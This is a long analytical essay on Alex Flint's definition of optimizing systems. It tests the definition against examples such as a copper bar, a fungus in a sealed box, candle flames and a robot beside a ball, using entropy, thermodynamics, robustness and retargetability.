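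Daniel C uses Kolmogorov complexity to give a physical state an entropy that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Suppose the memory of Maxwell's demon contains a million alternating zeros and ones. Someone who doesn't know the pattern might assign it an entropy of a million bits, but a very short program can print the string, so its entropy by this measure is low. The demon could compress the string and use the freed memory to sort more molecules, so the low entropy describes what the demon can do. The choice of computer still affects the result, though Daniel C cites an argument that the effect is small for any computers people would realistically compare.

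This makes a good case that some measures of order are objective. But the method assigns an entropy to a state only after somebody has divided the system into coarse states, and it doesn't choose the target. Preferring simple targets also makes it harder to exclude the metal bar, because "the same temperature everywhere" is about as simple as a target can be. Similarly, "every ball is stationary" is far simpler than the blueprint of a house. Occam's razor therefore removes the dummy variables but doesn't answer the charge of triviality.

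Restricting the definition to macrostates that people care about makes the verdict depend on who is interested. The restriction can exclude the yellowing leaf, but only until a botanist takes an interest in it. An engineer who solders copper cares about how evenly the bar heats, so the bar's heating would count as optimization in the workshop but perhaps not elsewhere. Bedau rejected a similar condition on goals because it made them depend on human interests.

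Another commenter argued that applying Flint's definition depends mostly on the observer's sense that the target forms a natural class, which in turn depends on what the observer has seen before. A strong chess player can steer many different positions towards checkmate, but someone who doesn't know the rules may see no target, because the set of checkmates looks to them as arbitrary as a random list of positions. The rules are short, however, so a shared standard of simplicity would count the checkmates as a class whether or not the observer plays. Such a standard would make the natural-class condition less dependent on the observer, but it would also turn the condition into another version of Occam's razor, and the metal bar would meet the definition again.

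In each case, an observer's interests or knowledge may determine which question to ask, but not the answer. Once someone has specified the variables, the target, the basin, the perturbations and the time limit, nobody's opinion affects whether the copper bar converges. Similarly, a passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and the two statements don't conflict.

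Other concepts depend on such choices too, as Flint's definition does. The entropy of a gas depends on how physicists group its microstates, and Yudkowsky's measure depends on a ranking of outcomes and a way of counting them. In mathematics, x = 0 minimizes x² and maximizes −x², and nobody considers this a defect in the concept of a minimum. But a mathematician states the function first, whereas Flint writes that optimizing systems "are not something that are designed but are discovered". An investigator can discover that a particular system converges on a particular target. The claim that it converges on some target or other is true of so many systems that it is hardly informative.

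One group applied the definition to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The group at first counted an empty board as an optimizing system, since small clusters of live cells added to it often die out and leave it empty again. They then realized that any finite pattern would qualify by this standard, because it is similarly robust to clusters that die out by themselves. They revised their account because this result wasn't interesting.

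Kosoy's review of *The ground of optimization* argues that under Flint's broad definition, research on "optimization risks" would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI, although these dangers need very different solutions. She thinks the account is missing learning, which distinguishes agents because they can steer towards an outcome in many environments without knowing in advance which one they are in. But she does not propose adding learning to the definition of optimization, so a metal bar can lack it and still be an optimizing system.

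## A seed and a fungus in a sealed box, and exclusions based on dissipation

The metal bar and the hot rock led some of Flint's readers to think his definition covers nearly everything, but another reader argued that no isolated physical system meets it. Entropy in an isolated system tends to rise, so the system should have more possible final states than possible starting states. The target set would then never be smaller than the basin.

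The reader began with a seed in soil under sunlight. The seed, soil and incoming light can be arranged in far fewer ways than the tree, soil and heat that replace them. Much of the difference comes from the sunlight, which has little entropy for its energy because the Sun's surface is so hot. Each joule that ends up as heat at 300 K adds about 3 × 10²⁰ bits of entropy.

One could answer that the tree isn't isolated, since light comes in and heat goes out. The reader therefore turned to a fungus that grows from spores in a closed box of soil and air, and needs no light or anything else from outside. The reader claimed that there are vastly more ways to arrange atoms into a grown mushroom than into soil with the nutrients for one. This is doubtful for the mushroom alone but right for the whole box, which also contains the heat and carbon dioxide that the fungus gives off. When a fungus uses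 a molecule of glucose for energy, the total entropy rises by roughly 1,700 bits, while building that molecule from carbon dioxide and water lowers the entropy of the materials by only about 45 bits.

Liouville's theorem makes the objection exact if one counts microstates. If all the microstates in the basin end up in the target set, that set must have at least the basin's volume.

Flint's own analysis of a tree doesn't settle this. He seals off a 100-metre cube of space containing soil, air and one tree, and observes that nearly all arrangements of its atoms are a hazy gas and only a tiny fraction are fully grown trees. But this compares the target with every possible arrangement, whereas his definition compares it with the basin, which contains only arrangements with a viable tree or seed. Sealing the cube also shuts out sunlight, so the tree would die without a lamp, which makes the fungus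 a cleaner test.

### Power sources and time limits

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint concedes that in one sense there are no optimizing systems at all. Any of his examples, if sealed in a chamber for long enough, would run out of power and break down into a uniform gas. He doesn't find this very troubling, since people say that a thermostat keeps a house at a steady temperature without adding that both will eventually decay.

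He still suggests two ways to refine the definition. One is the time limit, and the other is to assume an external power source when analysing the system.

The time limit deals with systems that reach their target and later fall apart. It doesn't help with the fungus, which raises the entropy of its box from the moment it starts to grow. The external power source is a better answer, because a system with one isn't isolated, so the argument from Liouville's theorem doesn't apply.

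Another reader agreed with this but added that the entropy needs somewhere to go. Suppose lamps supply Flint's cube with 200 watts per square metre of ground. If no heat escapes or soaks into the soil, the air warms by 1 °C about every seven minutes, and the tree soon dies. The reader proposed assuming both a low-entropy power source and a sink for entropy. A system that narrows its possibilities by X bits would then have to send at least X bits into the sink. The reader was unsure whether anyone could define the source and the sink rigorously.

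### Excluding whatever rising entropy explains

Entropy might also help answer the complaint that the definition admits too much. The simplest rule is that convergence doesn't count as optimization if rising entropy explains it.

Flint comes close to this rule in his replies to readers. When asked whether a rotting leaf or an ageing body is an optimizer, he said that both, like the hot rock, are examples of entropy increasing. His reason was the size of the target, which takes up most of the configuration space, though at least one reader took him to be excluding all processes that increase entropy. He also accepted the ball rolling downhill, even though it raises the total entropy. The general rule is therefore reconstructed from his replies and doesn't seem to have a published defence.

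The rule excludes the ball, the damped pendulum, the gas and the metal bar. It also excludes trees and thermostats. Trees turn sunlight into heat, and a thermostat that runs a one-kilowatt electric heater in a room at 20 °C adds about 3.4 joules per kelvin to the total entropy every second.

Computers fail as well, and better engineering can't fully prevent it. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost in heat. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. The cell has lost one bit of entropy, so its surroundings must gain at least one bit. At temperature T, this requires heat of at least

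k_B T ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at 300 K

Flint's square-root program overwrites each guess with the next, and many starting guesses end at nearly the same answer, so the computer loses information about where it began. Losing information means releasing heat, but the minimum amount is tiny. If a computer resets a 64-bit variable that was equally likely to hold any value, it erases 64 bits and must release at least 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A laptop that draws 50 watts releases nearly 3 × 10²⁰ times as much every second.

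A defender of the rule could stress the word "explains". Rising entropy accompanies the growth of a tree, but it doesn't explain why the atoms form a tree and not something else. But rising entropy doesn't explain where the ball stops either, since that depends on the shape of the bowl. Any reading of the rule that excludes the ball therefore also excludes the tree and the computer. The rule excludes the gas and the metal bar however strictly it is read, because the number of microstates explains nearly everything about where they settle.

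People also sometimes want entropy to rise. Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, give the examples of stirring coffee to dissolve the sugar, clearing brush from a stream and chewing food. Each action has an obvious purpose even though it removes an obstacle to rising entropy.

### Lowering the entropy of a part

A more careful rule is that optimization lowers the entropy of a subsystem and exports at least as much entropy elsewhere. The second law already guarantees the export, because total entropy doesn't fall, so whether a process counts as optimization depends almost entirely on whether some part loses entropy.

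Daniel C's December 2025 post on algorithmic thermodynamics gives the physics behind the test, connecting the second law to the reversibility of physics. Suppose an isolated system's phase space is divided into cells of equal volume, and the chance of moving from one cell to another depends only on the current cell. Because the motion preserves volume, the fractions of the cells that flow into any given cell add up to one. Each cell's new probability is therefore a weighted average of the old probabilities, and averaging makes them more even. For example, if two cells have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a tenth of each crosses over, the new probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits.

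An agent can therefore lower the entropy of a subsystem only if it accounts for the difference. Daniel C divides the world into the agent, the subsystem and the rest of the environment, and distinguishes three types of optimization:

- **Waste heat.** The agent lowers the subsystem's entropy and releases heat into the environment.
- **Measurement.** The agent's memory takes up the entropy that the subsystem loses, as in the case of Maxwell's demon.
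- **Existing information.** The agent already has information about the subsystem and uses it to put the subsystem in a known state.

The last type is the most surprising, because it need not raise entropy anywhere. Suppose a coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and a robot's memory already holds a correct record of which. The robot turns the coin over if the record is "tails", so the coin always ends up showing heads. The entropy of the memory and the coin together is

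H(memory, coin) = H(memory) + H(coin) − I

where I is their mutual information, the number of bits that either one gives about the other. Before the robot acts, this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Afterwards it is 1 + 0 − 0, which is still 1 bit. The coin has lost a bit of entropy, but the entropy of the memory hasn't changed.

The requirement to export at least as much entropy is therefore too strong, and so is the reader's proposal about sending X bits into a sink. The requirement does hold if we also count the earlier step in which the robot recorded the coin's position, because the memory gained a bit then.

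Daniel C measures a state's entropy by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is lower when the state has patterns. Patterns make all three types easier. An agent can compress patterned waste before releasing it, but not after it has mixed with the environment. A demon needs less memory to record a patterned gas, and a short program that computes the gas's arrangement can replace a long record.

The post assumes from the start that an agent is steering something, and works out what physics requires of that agent. It doesn't propose the export of entropy as a test of whether a system is optimizing. The subsystem test is therefore another reconstruction, and it gives odd results when there is no agent.

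The ball passes because its position and velocity lose up to 61 bits of entropy while the surroundings gain far more. The isolated gas fails because its entropy rises by one bit per molecule when its volume doubles. But the left half of the box passes if it is chosen as the subsystem, because half the molecules leave and take roughly half of its entropy with them. One could require the subsystem to consist of the same particles throughout, but that is awkward for a tree, which takes in most of its material as it grows.

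Water passes when it freezes. Each gram releases 334 joules at 273 K, so it loses

334 / 273 ≈ 1.22 joules per kelvin

or about 3.8 bits per molecule. If the surrounding air is at −10 °C, the same heat raises the air's entropy by about 1.27 joules per kelvin. A pond that partly thaws in the afternoon freezes again at night, so it even recovers from disturbances. Nothing steers the water towards becoming ice. Some physicists would accept this result, since the paper on physics-based chips lists crystal formation as an example of natural optimization. But it is no use to anyone who adopted the test in order to exclude the ball.

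The test also excludes some systems that people would want to count as optimizers. When a thermostat warms a sealed 50 m³ room from 10 °C to 20 °C, the entropy of the air rises by about 1,500 joules per kelvin. The thermostat does reduce uncertainty about the room's temperature, which is closer to Daniel C's picture of many starting points leading to a few outcomes, but a spreading gas reduces uncertainty about its density in the same way. The thermostat and the gas both fail if the test measures the entropy of the air or the gas itself, and both pass if it measures uncertainty about one chosen quantity.

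### Working against a passive tendency

A cup of coffee cools to room temperature, and a refrigerator cools a carton of milk to 4 °C. Both recover from disturbances, since the coffee cools again after someone reheats it and the milk cools again after someone leaves it out and puts it back. Both pass the subsystem test. A 250 g cup of coffee that cools from 80 °C to 20 °C loses about 195 joules per kelvin of entropy, while the room gains about 214.

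The refrigerator needs power, while the coffee reaches room temperature and stays there without any. In a room at 20 °C, removing 100 joules of heat from a compartment at 4 °C takes at least 5.8 joules of work. If someone unplugs the refrigerator, the milk warms up.

This suggests a supply test, which requires an optimizer to draw on a supply of free energy to move against its passive tendency. Not every energy source counts as such a supply. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* distinguishes a heat bath, which provides only degraded thermal energy, from a driving force that can do mechanical or chemical work. Its examples of driven systems include a regularly shaken Petri dish and a puddle of primordial soup occasionally struck by lightning.

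The supply test has published defenders, although they write about goals, and using their idea to decide what counts as optimization is a further step. The clearest defence is *Goal-directedness*, a 1991 Principia Cybernetica Web entry by F. Heylighen and C. Joslyn. They grant that goals resemble stable equilibria, because in both cases different starting states lead to the same final state. But they argue that a stable system returns to equilibrium without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed system has to intervene to maintain a state that otherwise wouldn't be an equilibrium. Their main example is a room with a thermostat. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022), Heylighen likewise interprets a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium, and argues that this explains plasticity, persistence and negative feedback.

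It works well on Bedau's main cases. The marble and the damped pendulum fail, as do the pendulums with a rubber band, a balloon or a permanent magnet. The regulation of water in the blood passes because the animal's metabolism powers it. Trees and working computers also pass, as does the fungus while its nutrients last.

But the supply test can give different results for two systems that move in exactly the same way. Suppose a steel ball on a level tray rolls to a spot above a permanent magnet. It fails the test, since the magnet needs no power. Now suppose an electromagnet produces the same field instead. Without current, the ball would stay wherever someone put it, so it now uses a supply to move against its passive tendency. This ball passes the test, though it seems no more goal-directed than the first.

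The test also conflicts with Flint's decision to consider whole systems. The fungus grows against a tendency to decay, and its nutrients are the supply. The sealed box as a whole has no external supply and does only what it does when left alone. The fungus therefore passes the test only if we treat it as separate from its food, which brings back something like the division between the engine and the rest of the system that Flint wanted to avoid. His suggestion of an external power source already requires a similar boundary.

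### Candle flames and convection cells

A burning candle meets the supply test without any evident goal. Heat from the flame melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, and the vapour burns and melts more wax. The flame releases about 70 watts and keeps its gas far hotter than the room. It soon recovers its shape after a light draught, but a strong puff puts it out.

Convection cells are another example. If someone heats a layer of oil from below, the oil stays still at first and conducts the heat upwards. Above a certain temperature difference, it starts to circulate in a regular pattern. In a 5 mm layer of silicone oil a hundred times as viscous as water, between two horizontal plates, this takes a difference of about 16 °C. If stirring breaks up the cells, they form again, but they disappear if the heating stops.

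The table compares the subsystem and supply tests with what most people would probably say. It has no column for the rule against rising entropy, because all of these processes raise the total entropy.

| Case | Seems directed at its outcome | Subsystem test | Supply test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball settling in a bowl | No | Passes | Fails |
| Isolated gas spreading | No | Fails | Fails |
| Coffee cooling | No | Passes | Fails |
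| Water freezing outdoors | No | Passes | Fails |
| Tree growing in sunlight | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Thermostat warming a cold room | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| Refrigerator cooling milk | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Person stirring sugar into tea | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Candle flame | No | Fails | Passes |
| Convection cells in oil | No | Passes | Passes |

The results for the subsystem test are based on measuring the entropy of the material itself. That test conflicts with intuition in six cases, and the supply test does so in three. These totals would be different with other examples, or if the scorer already accepted the ball as a weak optimizer.

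The person stirring tea fails the supply test because the sugar would spread out anyway. Deacon and García-Valdecasas count work that changes the rate of a spontaneous process as well as work that reverses it. That would include the stirring, but also wind that mixes a pond. They therefore add that the work must benefit some ultimate recipient, which raises again Bedau's question of what makes something good for a plant but not for a vortex.

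### What a supply of energy leaves out

Several defenders of natural goals agree that using energy isn't enough to make a process goal-directed. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues divided active behaviour into purposeful and random kinds. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, says that processes far from equilibrium are not in themselves directed at ends. For that, he also requires an individual that can act on its own behalf and for a beneficiary.

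Deacon and García-Valdecasas explain the difference by separating "terminal" processes from "target-directed" ones. A terminal process runs until some quantity reaches an extreme set by external conditions. Their examples are falling objects, magnets attracting each other, dissolving sugar and thawing food. A target-directed process stops at a value that depends on conditions within the system.

They classify convection cells as terminal despite the energy supply, because the cells speed up the flow of heat and so help to exhaust the temperature difference that sustains them. The cells also can't reproduce, and their pattern depends on the heating and the material, with nothing inside that specifies it. The first reason relies partly on the disputed principle that such systems maximize their production of entropy.

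Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe a hypothetical molecular system called an autogen to show how a target could arise from terminal processes. Two catalysts each help to produce the other, and a by-product of these reactions assembles itself into a shell. Without the shell, the reactions would use up their ingredients and the catalysts would drift apart. But the shell tends to form where the reactions are fastest, so it can enclose the catalysts before that happens. If the shell later breaks where ingredients are available, the reactions start again and produce a new shell.

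The autogen repairs itself, which neither a flame nor a convection cell does in the same way. But in a sealed flask, autogens would form and re-form only until the ingredients ran out, and total entropy would rise throughout, so the process as a whole also looks terminal. Whether the controlling conditions are internal depends on where one draws the boundary. Self-repair is also too strict a requirement for an optimizing system, since a laptop running gradient descent can't repair its own circuits.

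Another way to exclude the flame is to require information. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) proposes that goals emerge by degrees when systems far from equilibrium acquire reliable information about their environment and use it to keep themselves going. A candle has a supply of energy but nothing that senses the room and adjusts the flame.

A theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd makes the role of information more precise. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* introduces it by comparing earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs reduce noise without detecting it, whereas the headphones detect the incoming sound and produce an opposite wave. Let X be the state of an environment and A the action that a controller takes. The theorem says that

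ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A)

where ΔH is the fall in the environment's entropy, and ΔH_blind is the largest fall possible when the action doesn't depend on the state. Each further bit of reduction requires at least one bit of mutual information between the action and the state.

In the post's example, a computer picks a random five-bit string and a player enters a five-bit string. If the strings match, the computer outputs five zeros. Otherwise, it outputs its own string. If the player uses the best strategy, the output's entropy is about 4.94 bits when the player sees none of the computer's string, about 4.85 bits when the player sees the first bit, and zero when the player sees all five.

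A heater shows why this matters for the supply test. Suppose a room loses 50 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. A one-kilowatt heater running constantly keeps the room 20 °C warmer than outdoors, so the room varies from 20 °C to 30 °C as the outside temperature varies from 0 °C to 10 °C. A thermostat controlling the same heater can hold the room at about 20 °C throughout. Both systems use a supply to keep the room warm, but only the thermostat responds to the room's temperature.

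Applying the theorem requires deciding what counts as the controller. If the bowl is part of the environment, the ball's entropy falls by up to 61 bits without any controller that observes the ball. If the bowl's sideways push counts as the controller's action, that action depends on the ball's exact position and so shares a great deal of information with it. An engineer could argue that the bowl belongs to the environment because it has no sensor whose signal someone could cut off, but that argument is based on the mechanism, not the theorem.

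## A ball with a robot beside it, and optimization as a matter of degree

Flint thinks optimization comes in degrees, so he doesn't need a test that excludes the ball. *The ground of optimization* illustrates this by comparing a ball alone in a valley with a ball that has an intelligent robot beside it, whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. Both systems have the same target set and range of starting places.

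If someone builds a barrier partway down the slope, the lone ball stops against it, whereas the robot can lift the ball over. A well-designed robot could deal with many other obstacles that gravity can't overcome, so Flint considers the system with the robot more robust. He imagines a series of systems between these two, each a little more robust than the last, and concludes that no sharp boundary separates systems that optimize from systems that don't. The lone ball does optimize, but more weakly than the ball with the robot.

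### Why the size of the target can't do the grading

A reader asked Flint about a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by comparing the size of the target set with the size of the basin, and said the rock's degree of optimization is zero because its target and basin are the same size.

This measure works for the rock but can't separate the ball from the robot. Suppose a bowl has a radius of 10 cm and the ball always stops within 1 mm of the centre. The target then takes up 1/10,000 of the bowl's area, which gives a score of

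log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits

A robot that carries the ball to the centre with the same precision also scores 13.3 bits, because the score depends on where the ball ends up and not on what could have stopped it.

Treating barriers as part of the configuration does little to separate the robot's score from the lone ball's. Suppose a circular wall 5 cm from the centre may be present or absent. When it is present, a ball released from rest outside the wall can't get in, so only the inner quarter of the bowl is in the lone ball's basin. Averaged over the two cases, that basin is 6,250 times as large as the target, for a score of 12.6 bits. The robot can cross the wall, so its basin is still 10,000 times as large as the target, but this puts its score only about 0.7 bits above the lone ball's.

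The same reader raised another problem, that the goal of moving as fast as possible has no final destination. Flint considered replacing the target set with a ranking of all configurations from worst to best, but he saw that he would need some measure of how tightly the ranking constrains the system. Otherwise, one could rank configurations by entropy and call every physical system an optimizer. He asked whether the reader knew of a suitable measure.

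Systems could also be graded by the information they use. Daniel C argues that an agent's beliefs must be physically encoded in the agent, and that the information this encoding shares with the environment determines how much the agent can optimize. A robot that picks up the ball has to find it first, and locating it to within a millimetre takes about 13 bits. The bowl narrows the ball's position just as much by turning its motion into heat, without recording where the ball was. But a robot could sweep its arm inwards around the whole bowl and push the ball to the centre without ever locating it. The amount of information therefore depends on the robot's method and doesn't measure how many obstacles the robot can overcome.

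### Counting the ways to disturb a system

If robustness means how many variables one can disturb and how far, the metal bar that readers raised as an objection to Flint's definition is extremely robust. A copper bar 10 cm long and 1 cm² in cross-section contains about 8.5 × 10²³ atoms, and jostling any of them doesn't stop the bar from reaching an even temperature. If someone saws off half of the bar, the remaining half evens out four times as fast, whereas a laptop running gradient descent would stop if it were sawn in half.

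Flint also admits that the robot makes the system fragile in new ways. Someone can disable the robot by cutting a wire or flipping a single bit in a critical memory cell, while few changes that small would keep a lone ball from reaching the bottom. A robot with a gigabyte of memory has eight billion bits. If one in a thousand is critical, eight million single-bit changes would disable the robot, none of which is possible with the lone ball.

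He connects this fragility with what he calls duality, which is how far one can separate the part of a system that optimizes (the engine) from the part it optimizes (the object). A highly dualistic system may withstand many changes to the object but fail after a small change to the engine. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if someone moves it to another part of the road, but not if someone alters critical code in its computer. A tree has no such division and can grow a new trunk from the stump.

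A disabled robot does less harm than Flint's account suggests, because gravity still works. Unless the robot falls in the ball's way, the ball goes back to rolling unaided. A fault that changes the robot's goal is more serious. Flint's example is a reversed sign in the code, which makes the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest.

We can combine these effects by weighting each disturbance by how often it occurs. Suppose a barrier blocks the ball in 20% of trials, the robot breaks down in 1%, and it reverses its goal in another 0.1%. The lone ball reaches the bottom 80% of the time. With the robot, the ball fails to arrive only when the goal is reversed or when a barrier and a breakdown coincide. This happens in about 0.3% of trials, so the robot raises the success rate to 99.7%. In a valley without barriers, however, the lone ball always arrives, and adding the robot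 lowers the success rate to 99.9%.

Weighting by frequency also prevents the copper bar from scoring highly just because it has so many atoms. But the degree of optimization then depends on the surroundings, so the same robot can increase it in one valley and reduce it in another.

The frequency of accidental disturbances doesn't measure how robust a system is when an opponent chooses them. A random bit flip has one chance in a thousand of disabling the robot in the example above, but an opponent with access to its memory can pick a critical bit every time. If the opponent can only build barriers, the robot may get past one after another, while the lone ball stops at the first. The copper bar recovers from any brief heating, but a flame that supplies 10 watts to one end of an otherwise insulated bar keeps the ends about 12 °C apart for as long as it burns. A robustness grade therefore has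 to specify both what the opponent can do and how often accidents happen.

### Retargetability as a second scale

Flint's other scale is retargetability, or whether a microscopic change can give a system a different target set while it remains an optimizing system. If a robot's job is to move a vase to a certain place, changing a few memory cells can make it move the vase somewhere else. A microscopic change generally won't make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. A tree is an intermediate case, because giving its leaves a different shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once.

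Someone who can choose the new target can use such a system for their own purposes, and Flint suggests this property may point towards something like the concept of an agent.

Anyone can change where the ball settles by tilting the bowl. But raising one side of a bowl 20 cm across by about 3.5 mm, which tilts it by one degree, moves the ball's resting place only about 3.5 mm. By contrast, an invisible change in one of the robot's memory cells can move its target from the bottom of the valley to the top.

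The number of available targets also matters, not only how large an effect a small change has. A marble run may have a light flap that directs each marble into one of two trays. Moving the flap by a centimetre can move the target by a metre, but there are only two targets. A robot that can leave a ball anywhere in the 10 cm bowl, to within a millimetre, has about 10,000. That is about 13 bits of choice, compared with 1 bit for the flap.

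Robustness and retargetability can also rank the same systems differently:

| System | Recovers from | Fails after | Change that gives it a new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | A push | A barrier | Tilting or reshaping the bowl |
| Ball with a robot | A push or a barrier | A barrier and a breakdown together | Altering a few bits of memory |
| Copper bar | Brief heating or the loss of a piece | Steady heating at one end | Holding its ends at different temperatures |
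| Tree | The loss of its trunk | The loss of its water | Changing the DNA in every cell |
| Room with a thermostat | A door left open for a while | A cut wire | Turning the dial |

The tree survives damage that would destroy a thermostat, but the thermostat is far easier to retarget. Combining these properties into a single degree of optimization would require deciding how much each one counts.

Retargetability also has an awkward consequence. Suppose a manufacturer stores the robot's goal in a hundred separate chips and makes the robot follow the majority. No microscopic change can then give the robot a new goal. It handles the ball as before and is less likely to go wrong, yet it is less retargetable. It would be strange to say that protecting the robot's goal made the robot a weaker optimizer.

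A commenter on Flint's essay suggested grading the robot separately from the system around it. Under this proposal, an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the environment into an optimizing system with the right target. The object's performance depends on how quickly and robustly the system then reaches the target. Its general intelligence depends on how many different tasks it can solve and how well. A versatile robot would therefore rank above a bowl, which can centre a ball placed in it but can solve few other tasks.

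This ranks the bowl and the robot sensibly, but it is vulnerable to an objection Filan had raised against Yudkowsky's definition. Filan pointed out that a person can't earn money without a liver, and asked whether the liver is therefore an optimizer for making money. If adding an object is the test, a liver transplant turns a dying worker and the economy into a system that tends towards a higher bank balance. The liver would then count as an optimizer for nearly everything its owner can do. Flint avoids the problem by not asking which part does the optimizing, but that means he can't grade the robot separately from the valley and the ball.

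### Whether running water can be retargeted

People had argued about retargetability on LessWrong before Flint's essay, in the thread about whether markets optimize. One participant held that water flowing downhill is an optimization process and, when asked what it optimizes, answered "entropy". Another conceded that the water resembles natural selection and rational choice in that each has an objective function and makes steady progress on it, with no guarantee of reaching the best result in a finite time.

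The second participant argued that the water lacks retargetability. When the environment changes, different organisms become fit, and the same selection mechanism takes the population in a new direction. Training can likewise change a rational agent's tastes, and so its choices. He found it harder to imagine changing what "downhill" means for water. He said he might count a table of rolling iron balls with magnets underneath as optimization if the result could be tuned.

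The first participant replied that water can perform gradient descent on any function of one or two variables, as long as someone shapes the ground to match. He added that extending this to more dimensions would not be very difficult conceptually. He also suspected that his opponent had invented the retargetability requirement, and asked for a reference to support it.

The reply about shaping the ground is a good one. Reshaping a hillside changes where the water goes, much as a colder climate changes which animals thrive. The water still flows downhill, just as natural selection still favours whatever leaves more offspring. If a new environment counts as a new target for natural selection, a new landscape should count as a new target for water.

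The remaining difference is how easy the change is, and water isn't always harder to change. Lowering a hectare of hillside by a metre means moving 10,000 m³ of earth. But where a stream runs close to the crest between two valleys, digging a shallow trench to send it into the other valley may take an afternoon, while breeding animals for a new trait usually takes generations.

The number of variables is a firmer limit. A hillside's height depends on only two horizontal coordinates, while a program can descend a function of a million variables if someone gives it a longer list of numbers. This limit doesn't apply to physical systems in general, since engineers have built devices with many more adjustable variables that also settle by themselves.

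### An explanation that generalizes

Another LessWrong contributor wanted a narrower definition than Flint's. The contributor argued that under Flint's definition a toaster is an optimizer, because the bread ends up brown or burnt however one rearranges it, and that a starving animal is also one, because it tends towards having no body fat even while it is desperately looking for food.

Informally, the contributor defines an optimizer as a system that does well on some objective "for a reason that generalizes". To specify a system that does unusually well on a new objective, one can describe it from scratch or describe a change to an existing system. If the second description is significantly shorter for a wide range of objectives, the existing system is an optimizer. A human qualifies, because one can specify a paperclip-maker by describing a human obsessed with paperclips. A toaster doesn't,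 because its workings are of little help in specifying anything else.

This definition is about descriptions rather than small physical changes, so it handles the robot with a hundred chips better than Flint's scale does. The same robot is easy to describe with another goal, even if actually changing its goal is hard.

A commenter objected that some chess programs rely on many hard-coded rules about chess and perhaps a manual of openings. Such a program is hard to convert to checkers or Go, so the definition seemed to cover only general optimizers. The contributor answered that the conversion need not be easy, as long as the existing program helps with it. For instance, if the program plans its moves with a standard search algorithm, one could keep that algorithm and replace the heuristics, the goal and the model of the board.

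The answer works for programs that search, but it doesn't cover one that looks up its moves in a finished table. Chess has such tables, which list the best move in every position with only a few pieces left. A program with one of these tables plays those positions perfectly, but the table is no help with checkers. The contributor could accept that such a program isn't an optimizer, having already said the same of an imaginary alien drone that conquers worlds by reflex. Because the drone would be as dangerous as an optimizer, the contributor doubted that the label matters much.

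The ball poses a different problem for the informal version. It reaches the bottom because it loses energy whenever it moves and can rest only where the ground is level. That explanation applies to any landscape, so someone who understood one bowl could carve another to minimize almost any smooth function of two variables. Unlike the toaster, the ball does well for a reason that generalizes. One could exclude the ball by requiring a wider range of objectives, but then somebody has to decide how wide, which makes the definition a matter of degree again.

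### Learning and uncertain outcomes

Flint distinguishes optimizing systems from agents. He counts a tree as an optimizing system but not an agent, and a robot whose goal is to move a ball to a particular place as both. In a review of *The ground of optimization*, Kosoy complains that Flint doesn't explain the difference, and she proposes the formula "agency = optimization + learning".

Suppose a robot can move a ball only by pressing a red button or a blue one. In one room, the red button moves the ball towards the centre and the blue one moves it away. In another room, the buttons do the opposite. No fixed rule that chooses a button from the ball's position alone will work in both rooms. A robot that doesn't know which room it is in can press one button, see which way the ball moves, and then either keep using that button or switch to the other.

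A ball also reaches the bottom of many different bowls without any information about which one it is in, so success in many environments is not enough to show learning. The robot responds differently once it has seen what a button does, but the ball's past has no lasting effect on how it responds to a slope.

Another commenter thought agents differ from other optimizers in how they deal with uncertain outcomes. Suppose five states rank from worst to best as A, B, C, D and E. One action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone can't determine which action is better. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, both actions have an expected value of 2.4. If E is worth 5 points instead, the second action is better, with an expected value of 3. An agent therefore needs numerical values, while a system that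 only moves up a ranking doesn't need them.

Both proposals help distinguish the robot from the ball, but they do so by separating agents from other optimizing systems. If optimization required learning, Flint's program for computing the square root of two would not count, because nothing that happens during a run changes how it responds to the next guess.

### Computation and represented goals

The reader who raised the goal of moving as fast as possible preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs rather than its outcomes. This would cover a case that troubled another reader, a program that finds the best answer in one step without an initial guess. Flint replied that such methods are rare in practice and that programmers would most likely solve even linear equations with an iterative method. The claim about linear equations is doubtful, because standard software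 often solves them by elimination, in a fixed number of steps. A commenter gave a better reply, pointing out that the computer still passes through a series of physical states, so its initial state can serve as the starting configuration.

A definition based on computation has to specify when a physical system computes something. If following the right equation is enough, a ball in thick fluid computes gradient descent, but it doesn't if the system also has to generate candidate answers and compare them.

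*Selection vs Control* proposes splitting the concept of an optimizer along roughly these lines, though it gives examples instead of precise definitions. A program that compares designs performs selection, because it can try one, discard it and try another. A thermostat performs control, because it acts on a single room and can't undo what it has done. The ball follows only one path, so it doesn't select anything. If only selection counted as optimization, the ball would be excluded, but so would the thermostat and Flint's tree. A robot could do both by comparing several routes over a barrier before carrying the ball along one of them.

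In *Intentions*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky notes that a ball rolling down a slope seems to be trying to get around obstacles. He compares the ball with Builder, a program that stacks blocks into a tower. Builder takes the blocks back if someone takes them away, and rebuilds the tower if someone knocks it down.

Builder seems smarter than the ball because it overcomes more complicated obstacles. Flint ranks the robot above the ball for much the same reason. But Minsky thinks the impression fades once one knows how Builder works, since it just keeps finding blocks and putting them on other blocks. He argues that having a goal requires both persistence and an image or description of the desired state. Before agreeing that Builder wants a tower, he would check that it contains something like a description of one. He calls a mechanism with both ingredients a difference-engine.

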